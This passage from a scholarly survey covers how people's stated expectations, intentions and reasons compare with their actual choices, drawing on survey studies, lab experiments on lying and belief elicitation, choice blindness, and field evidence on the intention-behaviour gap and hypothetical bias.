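Economists have since used reported expectations in structural models of larger decisions. A structural model represents preferences and beliefs separately, so researchers can change one and predict what people would do. Economists usually estimate how risky incomes are from records of past earnings, but in a study of saving, Basso, Bover and colleagues (2026) used what households said they expected, allowing for rough and rounded answers. Households expected their incomes to be more persistent and less spread out than the records implied, and this changed how much the model predicted they would save as a precaution.

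A household may save little because it expects few bad years. An economist who assumes that its expectations match its pay records would conclude instead that it doesn't much mind bad years. The household may be right to expect few, since someone who already knows about next year's promotion faces less uncertainty than her pay records suggest.

Bonhomme and Denis (2026), in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, compare each Italian household with itself across two surveys. If a household's preferences stay the same while its expectations change, researchers can see how its spending responds. Bonhomme and Denis find that expected income affects spending even among households with the same current income. To predict the effect of a new income tax, they also have to assume that households would lower their expectations by the full amount of the tax.

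In *Subjective Expectations and Demand for Contraception* (2025), Miller, de Paula and Valente studied a case where what people say seems to conflict with what they choose. About a quarter of married women in sub-Saharan Africa say they don't want to become pregnant but use no contraception. Someone who looked only at their choices might conclude that they don't much mind becoming pregnant.

Miller and colleagues interviewed women in southern Mozambique who were living with a husband or partner and didn't want a child within two years. The women used dried beans on a grid to show the chance, out of 20, of pregnancy, side effects, a partner's approval and other outcomes, both with each contraceptive method they knew and with none. Forty percent underestimated the risk of pregnancy without contraception, which the World Health Organization puts at 85% within a year. Most also underestimated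 how well hormonal methods work.

The researchers combined these answers with the women's choices to estimate how much each consideration mattered to them. The model predicted how far contraceptive use would rise if something changed:

| Change | Predicted rise in use, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Women who underestimate the risk of pregnancy learn the true risk | 2.7 overall, 6.7 among those women |
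| Women learn how well each method works | Negligible |
| Every method becomes free and always available, with no waiting | 1.1 |
| Women become certain that their partners would approve | 7.5 |

Women were badly wrong about how well hormonal contraceptives work, but this hardly affected what they chose. Only their reports could reveal the error, and measuring its effect also required records of their choices. Some reports may also have been biased, although the researchers found it unlikely that women understated their risk of pregnancy to avoid seeming to have sex often.

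The interviewers ended by telling the women the true risk. Among those who had underestimated it, the average estimate rose by 23.5 percentage points, and the share who said they intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model had predicted that such a change in beliefs would raise actual use by 4.8 points. The agreement is encouraging, but the observed rise was in stated intentions rather than actual use.

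### What an honest yes or no can show

Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, asked how well stated intentions could predict behavior in the best case. He imagined honest respondents who know the exact probability that they will do something. When asked whether they will do it, they say yes if the probability is above one half. If everyone's probability is 51%, everyone says yes but, in a large group, only about 51% do it, even though nobody lied or misjudged the probability.

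A yes means only that the person's probability of doing it is between one half and 1, and a no that it is between 0 and one half. If a share q of a population says yes, the share who go on to do it can be anywhere from q/2 to (1 + q)/2. This range is always 50 percentage points wide, however many people answer.

Demographers had often expected the share of women who said they intended to have a child to match the share who later had one. In a 1970 American survey, 40.5% of women said they intended to have more children, and 34% had one in the next five years. The demographers Charles Westoff and Norman Ryder treated the gap as a forecasting error and looked for its cause. By Manski's rule, even if the women's forecasts had been as good as possible, the share who had a child could have been anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

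The range is wide, but some answers still fall outside it. In 1973, researchers asked Americans who had left high school the year before what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and later asked what they had done. The men's answers were:

| Activity | Did it, among those who said yes | Did it, among those who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 80% | 42% |
| Academic courses | 67% | 6% |
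| Military service | 67% | 1% |
| Vocational or technical courses | 16% | 3% |
| Homemaking | 9% | 0.4% |

The first three rows are consistent with perfect forecasting. In the last two, far fewer than half of those who said yes did what they expected. An event that changed everyone's plans at once could explain this, but Manski couldn't think of one and didn't try to explain the failures further. Still, those who said yes to vocational courses were about five times as likely to take them as those who said no, so the answers helped to predict behaviour.

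The wording of a question can also change an honest answer. Suppose a voter prefers a candidate to his rival by 1 unit of utility if the candidate is healthy, but prefers the rival by 3 units if the candidate is seriously ill. She thinks there is a 60% chance that he is healthy, and a medical examination tomorrow will show whether he is. If a pollster asks whom she expects to vote for next week, she names the candidate. If the pollster asks whom she would vote for today, she names the rival, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 is negative. Someone who heard both answers might think she had changed her mind or was being evasive.

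The same reasoning applies to the women in Mozambique. A woman whose chance of using contraception rises from 20% to 45% still says no, while one whose chance rises from 49% to 51% switches to yes. The share who say yes could therefore rise more than actual use does, or less.

Manski's remedy was to ask respondents for the probability that they will act. If they know their probabilities and report them, the average of their answers gives the share who will act.

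### How good the reported probabilities are

Numerical answers are easier to compare than verbal ones. Surveys used to ask whether losing one's job was "very likely" or "fairly likely", but Manski cites evidence that people differ widely in what they mean by such phrases. A percentage has a standard meaning, though many people round their answers.

A single outcome can't show whether one person's probability was right, since someone who gave rain a 30% chance may have judged well even if it rains. Researchers can therefore check only groups of answers. *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, an earlier study of contraceptive choice, found that women's expectations matched real outcomes on average but differed greatly from woman to woman, so assuming that each woman held the correct expectation would have been wrong for many of them. By contrast, *Subjective survival beliefs and the life-cycle model* (Jeong,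 Owadally and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's expectations of how long they will live depart from actuarial data in several countries.

People can accurately report a mistaken belief, as when a woman underestimates her risk of pregnancy and gives that estimate in a survey. A more serious problem is that some answers may express no belief at all. These surveys produce far more answers of exactly 50% than seems plausible, and some people apparently use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know.

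Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to detect some answers of 50% that don't reflect a definite expectation. Between 1999 and 2001, an American survey asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a mutual fund for a year. Respondents gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and then the chance that the investment would be worth more than each of four amounts. Someone who answered $600 and $1,100, for example, was first asked about $500. She should give a figure near 100%, because she has just said that the value wouldn't fall below $600. If she says 50%, her answers conflict so badly that she can't have had a definite expectation.

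By this test, at least 65% of the 50s conveyed no information. The true share may be higher, since Gouret counted only clear conflicts. Dropping every 50 would still leave at least 30% of the uninformative answers he found, mostly other round numbers such as 40 or 85. These figures concern the stock market, which many people never think about. People may have clearer expectations about their own jobs or families.

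Some of the apparent disagreement between respondents may also reflect how sure they are of their answers. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) cites an experiment by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber in which people who were less sure gave probabilities in a narrower range.

In a structural model, an error in a reported belief can cause an error in the estimate of what the person wants. Suppose a woman who uses no contraception has no idea how likely pregnancy is and answers 10 out of 20. If the researcher treats this answer as her real expectation, the model's estimate of how much she minds becoming pregnant will be too low or too high, depending on what guided her choice.

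Even a sound report can mislead if the researcher asks about too little. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) point out in *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior* that someone who is optimistic about shares may put more of her savings into them, but not if she is just as optimistic about every other investment. An economist who asked only about shares might think she ignores her own expectations or dislikes risk.

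Despite these faults, reported probabilities can improve predictions about real decisions. de Bresser (2020), in *Evaluating the accuracy of counterfactuals*, estimated models of work, saving and retirement from Dutch data from the 1990s, when people could retire from 59 without an actuarial reduction in their pensions. The Netherlands introduced such reductions in the early 2000s, so the models' predictions could be tested on later data. Using people's own survival expectations improved the predictions.

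### The expectation reported and the expectation acted on

All these studies must link the probability a person states to the one that guided her choice. Manski says he doesn't question, in most of his 2004 article, whether measured expectations faithfully describe what people believe. Bellemare and colleagues did question this and corrected for wording and random error, but they still had to assume that the corrected expectations were the ones behind the offers.

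*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses one function for the probabilities people state when predicting their own choices and another for what they do. The two can differ because people may misjudge themselves or misreport, but both functions depend on the same hidden characteristics of the person. If the researcher assumes correct expectations and no reporting bias, the stated probability equals the actual probability of the choice. Otherwise, the researcher needs another way to relate the two functions.

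Manski's 2017 review raises the possibility that people also mix up what they expect with what they want. A voter who says her party has an 80% chance of winning may be partly expressing a hope. An analyst who treated her answer as pure belief would then mistake some of her desire for belief. This differs from the problem of state-dependent utility, in which her beliefs and desires are distinct but her choices reveal only their product.

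The timing of the question matters too. Bellemare and colleagues asked for expectations after the offers so that the questions couldn't influence the offers, but proposers could then make their answers fit what they had done. Someone who offered €5.50 out of fairness might later decide that she had expected people to refuse a lower offer, and the model would then underestimate her concern for fairness. If many proposers had done this, the model should also have predicted too many selfish choices in the dictator game, but it predicted almost exactly how many people would give nothing. This suggests that not many proposers did so, but it doesn't show which of them reported the expectations they had acted on.

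## Laboratory experiments on lying, strategic answers and sincere error

Survey researchers can seldom check whether the expectation a person states is the one that guided their choice. Laboratory experimenters can arrange to know the truth, or at least how often each possible truth occurs, and compare it with what people say. Their experiments therefore measure parts of the reporting model that Nora's neighbour had to guess. Whether the results would help him depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Asking again reduces only random slips, but he can also correct for exaggeration if he knows its direction.

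### Lying about a die

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first roll. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing didn't reveal the first roll. They couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but they knew that honest reports from a large group would be spread evenly over the six payoffs. The table shows what 389 first-time participants claimed and what 41 newcomers, after reading the instructions, guessed the claims would be.

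| Payoff claimed | If all were honest | Actual claims | Newcomers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 francs | 16.7% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| 1 franc | 16.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| 2 francs | 16.7% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| 3 francs | 16.7% | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| 4 francs | 16.7% | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| 5 francs | 16.7% | 35.0% | 28.2% |

If nobody lies to earn less, everyone who reported a 6, which paid nothing, was telling the truth. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the 6.4% share who reported one implies that about 39% of the students would have been honest whatever they rolled. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would have claimed 5 francs whatever they rolled. Others lied but claimed only 4 francs. This seems to have hidden the lie well, since the newcomers expected no more claims of 4 francs than honest people would make. Some of these students may have claimed 4 francs out of modesty rather than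 to hide a lie, since four of 34 others also took 4 francs when they could simply name their payoff, with no die roll to lie about.

Because people lie in a predictable direction, some reports are more credible than others. A student who claimed nothing was almost certainly honest, while at least half of those who claimed 5 francs and over a third of those who claimed 4 were lying. Similarly, when Nora's landlord asked about the awning, he learned most from the answer that went against her interest.

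But a person's honesty can change, so a model that fits how someone reports on one occasion may not fit the next. Across all versions of the experiment, 111 students took part at least twice, and the share claiming one of the top two payoffs rose from 52% to 77%. Among those who had first claimed one of the four lower payoffs, 38% claimed the maximum the second time, more than twice the rate expected if everyone reported honestly.

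Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind with more than 44,000 participants. They measured how much of the possible gain from lying people took. In Zurich the average claim was 3.52 francs. The honest average is 2.50 and the maximum is 5, so the students took

(3.52 − 2.50) / (5 − 2.50) = 0.41,

or 41% of the possible gain. Across the 90 studies, people took only about a quarter and gave up the rest, and raising the stakes made little difference. Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments to find out why. The results favoured a combination of two motives: people dislike lying, and they also dislike looking like liars. The second motive would explain the claims of 4 francs, which look less suspicious than claims of 5. It also means that how honest someone is depends on who is listening and what the listener could find out.

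How much people lie also depends on the task. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, found that about as many people lied about die rolls as about how many puzzles they had solved, but that those who lied about dice exaggerated much more.

The method's main limitation for studying goals is that researchers must already know how often each answer is true. Experimenters know that about a sixth of the first rolls were 6s, but nobody knows in advance what share of umbrella carriers want shade. If 90% of them say "rain", a researcher can't tell how many are lying.

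### Exaggerating to someone who expects it

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the cheap-talk model with people who needed to influence a listener's decision, unlike most of the students who lied about the die. A sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a fixed amount known to both.

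According to the model, self-interested senders should reveal less as this amount grows, and nothing when it is 4. The table gives the correlation between the true number and the message, where 1 means full disclosure and 0 means the message is unrelated to the truth. The predictions are for the equilibrium that reveals the most.

| Overshoot the sender wants | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
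|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 |

Senders did reveal less as their interests moved away from the receivers', but in the last three rows they revealed more than the model allows. The students were mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar results in Taiwan.

A false message could still be informative. When senders wanted receivers to overshoot the true number by 4 and said "5", the number was 5 only 29% of the time. In 44% of cases it was 1, and the average was 3.25. A receiver who knew how senders exaggerated could have concluded that the number was probably low. But receivers trusted the messages too much. They earned about 66 points a round, when they could have expected about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. So an informative report can still leave a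 listener worse off if he misjudges how it relates to the truth.

Messages were hard to interpret partly because senders differed. Some told the truth, some named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and some tried to outguess a suspicious receiver. A message of "9" could come from a truthful sender who had seen a 9 or an exaggerator who had seen a 5. Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of the students to a type by looking at their choices over many rounds, but a receiver never met the same partner twice, so couldn't do the same. Experience didn't help either, since behaviour showed no clear trend over 31 rounds.

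Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, had the same students play two communication games and then report a die roll. Students' honesty about the die poorly predicted what they did in the games. If senders reveal so much because they dislike lying, those who were honest about the die should also have been honest with receivers.

In one of these games, most statements were true but gave the listener almost no information. The sender announced whether she would play H or T, and then she and the receiver each played one of the two. She wanted their choices to match, while the receiver wanted them to differ. About 59% of announcements were true. But senders announced H 64% of the time when they were going to play H and 62% of the time when they were going to play T. By Bayes' rule, hearing "H" multiplies the odds that the sender will play H by 0.64/0.62, or about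 1.03. Most announcements were true only because senders usually played H and usually announced H, whichever they were going to play.

### Paying people to say what they think

Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. They may believe different things, or they may be showing support for their party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some survey respondents a small reward for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When a second experiment also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. This suggests that many people had been giving the partisan answer without having a firm belief.

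Members of each party share errors of this kind, and the two parties' errors run in opposite directions, so surveying more Democrats and Republicans would only measure the false gap more precisely. Paying for correct answers helps because it gives respondents a reason to be accurate without telling them anything about the facts. But paid answers may still be insincere. Someone who thinks the official inflation figures are fake might report them anyway to collect the reward, and others may value cheering for their party more than a small payment. The remaining gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the real difference in beliefs.

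People who hold a mistaken belief may act differently from people who only report one. Tsakas gives the example of surveys in which most people say they drive better than average. If they believe it, they may take more risks on the road, but if they are only boasting, they may drive no differently.

Payment can also distort answers that would otherwise have been accurate. The scoring rule that failed to separate two descriptions of a voter, described earlier, has a second problem even when the person has no stake in the event. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on beliefs they had supplied themselves. They told students how likely it was that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and then asked them for that probability. If the chance was 80%, the rule gave these chances of winning an $8 prize:

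| Answer | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |

A student who says 0.7 lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and her chance is much better if the urn turns out to be blue. This may appeal to someone who wants to hedge or finds it hard to combine the two columns. When students saw the full payoffs, their false answers tended to move towards 50%. The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported an error rate of over 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently answered truthfully. Students who knew that a truthful answer was best for them, but not how much each answer paid, made far fewer errors, and those errors had no consistent direction. Another group became less truthful as they gradually learned the payoffs from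 feedback. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the movement towards 50%.

This shared error can change a conclusion about what people want. Danz and colleagues repeated a study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund in which men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women. When participants couldn't see the payoff details, men were more overconfident than women about their rank, which helped explain why more men competed. When participants saw the details, their reported beliefs bunched towards the middle, the gender gap in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who competed. A researcher who had only the second set of answers might have concluded that more men competed because men like competition more.

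Many studies have found that payment improves reports, so none of this shows that it usually does harm. But complicated payment schemes may not be worth the trouble. In an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, described in the research blog *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, such schemes didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

### Sincere reasons that are wrong

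Payment and privacy can't correct the mistakes of people who are already trying to tell the truth. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when interviewers suggested it might have.

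In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when someone later asked them for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this position work out what would plausibly make someone act that way, using ideas about motives that they share with everyone around them, rather than looking inward at all. The best evidence came from an experiment in which students read about a job applicant and rated her. The researchers varied facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The students then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how much such facts would influence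 someone. The two groups agreed closely, and both were mostly wrong about the actual effects, except on ratings of the applicant's intelligence.

Agreement among speakers is therefore weak evidence about their reasons. If a hundred shoppers say they chose their stockings for the knit, they may all be applying the same folk theory of why people choose stockings. Their friends probably hold that theory too, so in a survey like the one of umbrella carriers, people and their friends would tend to make the same mistakes about the people's reasons. The researcher may find the answers convincing because she shares the theory.

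Critics have questioned how much the stocking experiment shows. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each shopper saw the stockings in only one arrangement, so she could not have noticed an effect that the researchers could find only by comparing many people. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have influenced the choice through something the shoppers could report. A shopper who moves from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse will end up choosing a pair on the right. If she says she chose the pair that seemed best, her answer is true, although it leaves out the effect of the order.

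### Defending a choice one didn't make

A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden avoided the first of these objections. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps, including those they mentioned suspecting only afterwards. In the other cases they gave reasons, some of which referred to things that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. The experimenters therefore knew, for that individual and not only for a group, that such a reason couldn't have caused the original choice.

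The team called this choice blindness. They found no clear differences in confidence or detail between the reasons people gave for swapped photographs and for their real choices, so a listener couldn't have told the false reasons by how they sounded. In a later supermarket experiment, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled again what they thought was their choice. They noticed fewer than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

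Participants may have noticed the swaps but been too polite to say so. At the end of the face experiment, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, including whether people thought they would notice if someone swapped their photographs. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice. Participants may also have barely cared which face or jam they had chosen. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg therefore used a survey on moral questions and secretly reversed two of the statements that people had already rated. When the researchers asked them to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

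Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) ran a large political version in Argentina. Participants again accepted altered answers, but they were less confident about them than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. A listener who asks for a confidence rating can therefore detect an error that the speaker is unaware of.

### Wrong about the reason, right about the goal

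Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person usually knows more than an observer does about her own attention, feelings, plans and evaluations. They doubted only that she knows the process that led to them. A shopper who says "I'd like this pair" is right about which pair she wants, even if she is wrong that she chose it for the knit.

The distinction becomes harder to keep when someone uses the shopper's stated reason to predict what she will want elsewhere. Suppose her sister hears that she likes a fine knit and buys her the finest pair in another shop. The shopper may not care for it, because the knit had nothing to do with her choice. "I want a fine knit" is supposed to apply to many occasions, whereas "I want this pair" applies only to one. The more general a stated goal is, the more likely it is to depend on the speaker's theory of why she made her past choices.

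Choice blindness also raises doubt about whether people always have settled goals to report. Someone who defends the opposite of her earlier view may have forgotten a firm opinion, or she may never have had one. In the second case, neither answer reflected a settled attitude, and the correct latent agent model would leave open what she thinks.

A false report can also become true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues later asked people to choose again between the same faces. Those who had accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice were more likely to choose that face the second time. In political experiments, attitude changes were still detectable a week later, and they were larger when people had explained the altered answer in their own words. In the Argentine study, however, voting intentions didn't change. Where the effect occurs, a person who now says she prefers the face she first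 rejected may be reporting her current preference accurately, even though the experimenters caused that preference, but her report would mislead a listener who wants to know what she preferred before the swap.

### Thinking aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought researchers had been asking for the wrong kind of report. They argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report thoughts while they are attending to them. If asked later, people have to reconstruct those thoughts, and if asked about something they never attended to, they can only guess. The stocking interviews had both faults. Ericsson and Simon recommended asking people to say whatever passes through their minds while they work on a task, without explaining it.

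This avoids asking the speaker to explain what caused her choice. A shopper thinking aloud might say, "That's soft. This one's nice too, maybe nicer," as she moves along the row. The researcher could infer from many such remarks that she tends to favour whichever pair she touched last, although she never claims to know this.

Talking might also change how people think. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, although it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain their thoughts changed their performance, usually for the better. A transcript full of explanations may therefore describe thinking that happened only because people were asked to explain themselves.

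For identification, the important test is whether speech can separate two decision models that predict the same choices. The closest example here comes from the other game that Lafky and colleagues studied, although their participants wrote messages rather than speaking. A sender learned whether a colour was blue or green and sent one of three messages to a receiver. If the colour was green and the receiver took the message at face value, the sender could expect these payoffs:

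| Message | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|
| "The color is Blue" | 30 |
| "The color is Green" | 10 |
| "The color is either Blue or Green" | 50 |

The third message is true, so someone who refuses to lie can send it. It also pays the most, so someone who cares only about money will send it too. Senders chose it 53% of the time when the colour was green, but that choice alone doesn't show whether a sender refused to lie or cared only about money.

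The experimenters had put senders in teams of two. Before choosing, each sender wrote to her partner what she expected the receiver to do and how she thought their team should play. The computer then picked one partner's choice at random to count for both, so each had a reason to give good advice. Three assistants read all the transcripts and found a concern for payoffs in 95% of them and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6%. Given the expectations that senders wrote down, 85% of their messages were the most profitable ones. The senders' choices alone had fitted the strategic and honest models equally well, but the transcripts favour the strategic one.

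Advice to a teammate can differ from the sender's own reasoning. Both partners earned money from the result, so a sender with scruples might have argued from profit because she expected that to persuade her partner. But she wrote before she chose, so she wasn't justifying a choice she had already made.

Most think-aloud studies have been small because reading transcripts by hand is slow. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the Think-Aloud Method*, used language models to help with the work. They recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed each recording and turned it into a graph of the steps the player had considered, and its coding agreed moderately with that of human coders. The graphs can show when two players reached the same solution by different routes. But the experimenters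 set the same goal for every player, so the study provides evidence about how people decide and leaves open whether transcripts can also reveal what they want.

Automatic scoring could also reintroduce shared error. A language model learns about motives from what people write, so it may interpret an ambiguous remark as giving one of the usual reasons, just as a human coder would. Agreement between the model and the coder may therefore reflect the same folk theory that the shoppers used.

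A better test is whether the transcripts predict what people do when the two models imply different choices. In the colour game, experimenters could raise the sender's payoff for a successful lie about green from 30 to 60. Senders who wrote only about money should then start saying "Blue", and those who wrote about honesty should keep telling the truth. If both groups behaved alike, the transcripts would show only how people talk about their decisions, not how they make them.

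## Field comparisons of what people say with what they do

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what someone really wants, but they usually have records of what people said and what they did. Psychologists have compared the two mostly for healthy habits, for instance by asking people whether they intend to exercise and later checking whether they did. Economists have compared what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay.

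### Intentions and actions

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. Differences in intention therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared). For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 109 samples, which is about 17% of the variation.

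Most of the mismatches come from people who say they will act and then don't. In Sheeran's review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act didn't, while a median of only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did (reported in Prestwich et al., 2015). For exercise, *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) puts the gap at 48%, and *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports 47.6% from a later meta-analysis.

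A "no" therefore predicts what someone will do better than a "yes" does. But when people say "yes" and then don't act, that doesn't show they misreported their intentions. By Manski's rule, up to half of the people who honestly say "yes" could fail to act, even if they all knew their exact chances of acting.

A correlation between intentions and behaviour does not show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who has run every morning for years will say she intends to run tomorrow, but she may do so from habit, whatever she said. To test whether intentions affect behaviour, researchers have to change them. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

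Psychologists often take this as a sign that intentions do less than the correlations suggest. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, contrast correlations of 0.08 to 0.18 in experiments with 0.40 to 0.48 in other studies. But these figures measure different things. A rise of 0.36 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of 0.18 between receiving the treatment and acting, and the treatments changed intentions only moderately. If raising intentions by one standard deviation raised behaviour by 0.53, as Sheeran's correlation would suggest, then raising them by 0.66 should raise behaviour by

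0.66 × 0.53 = 0.35,

which is almost exactly what the experiments found. The same calculation for exercise predicts 0.45 × 0.41 = 0.18, and the experiments that Yang and colleagues cite found 0.15. So intentions seem to matter about as much as the correlations imply, provided that the treatments worked only by changing intentions.

A bigger problem is that the behaviour in this research is often self-reported too. In one review that Conner and Norman cite, people's intentions and sense of control explained 26% of the variation in physical activity when people reported their own activity, but only 12% when researchers measured it objectively. Someone who exaggerates her plans to exercise may also exaggerate how much she exercised, and then her two reports will agree because they share an error. Some researchers don't measure behaviour at all. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*,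 Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticise a study of nearly 8,000 people that was presented as motivating action but measured only intentions.

Figures for a group may also mislead about any one person. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, point out that keen people may exercise more than others even if nobody exercises more in their own keenest weeks. Intentions also change quickly. In one study they cite, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active was within the same person. Conner and Norman report that across seven studies of physical activity, stable intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 and unstable ones at only 0.27.

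### What people say they would pay

Economists use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as the survival of an endangered species. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Economists usually express it as a ratio, where 2 means people said they would pay twice what they paid.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 such ratios from 28 studies. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 from 87 studies, some of which used techniques to reduce the bias.

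| Comparisons | Number | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Atozou and colleagues, without correction techniques | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| Atozou and colleagues, with correction techniques | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a ratio can't go below 0 but has no upper limit. Suppose one group says it would pay four times what it actually pays, and another says it would pay a quarter. The mean of their ratios, 4 and 0.25, is 2.125, even though the first group overstates by the same factor as the second understates. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08. Leaving out just the highest would lower the mean from 2.60 to about 2.33 and hardly change the median.

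The bias also grows with the stated amount. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts a ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.84 when people say they would pay $7.18, and 2.59 when they say $26.55. The mean ratio, but not the median, fits the common belief that people overstate what they would pay two- or threefold. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, shows the same contrast. Stated amounts averaged 3.2 times actual ones, but a meta-analysis of the ratios put the overall figure at 1.79.

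In about 86% of Atozou and colleagues' comparisons, one group answered the hypothetical question and a different group paid, so these ratios usually can't show which individuals overstated what they would pay.

The correction techniques include warning people that hypothetical answers tend to be too high, and asking them afterwards how sure they are. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, find that both bring people's answers closer to what they pay. Murphy and colleagues state that they assume payments show what something is truly worth to people. That assumption is easy to accept for a punnet of strawberries, but someone may pay less for a forest that everyone can enjoy than it is worth to her, because she hopes that others will pay. Bringing her answer down to her payment would then make it less accurate.

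### Four explanations for one empty account

A gap between words and deeds doesn't show which of them is misleading. Suppose Nora tells her sister in January that she wants to save $200 a month. In December, her savings account is still empty. At least four latent agent models fit both facts:

- She has a weak will. She wants to save all year, but gives in whenever she sees something she likes.
- She was insincere. She never wanted to save, and said she did because her sister disapproves of her spending.
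- She has a false belief about her finances. She thinks her bank moves $200 from each month's pay into savings, but she never finished setting up the transfer.
- Her goal changed. She wanted to save in January, but in February she decided to spend the money on piano lessons.

What she told her sister was false only if she was insincere. Someone who concluded from her account that she had never wanted to save would be wrong in the other three cases.

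Gaps like Nora's are common. In 2002, the economists James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues reported on a survey of employees at an American company. Of every 100 employees, 68 said they were saving too little for retirement, and 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions in the next two months. Four months later, only 3 of those 24 had done so. Any of the four models could explain why the other 21 had not.

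More evidence could separate the models two at a time:

| Models | What to do | Under the first model | Under the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will or insincerity | Privately offer her an account that locks her money away for a year | She accepts | She declines |
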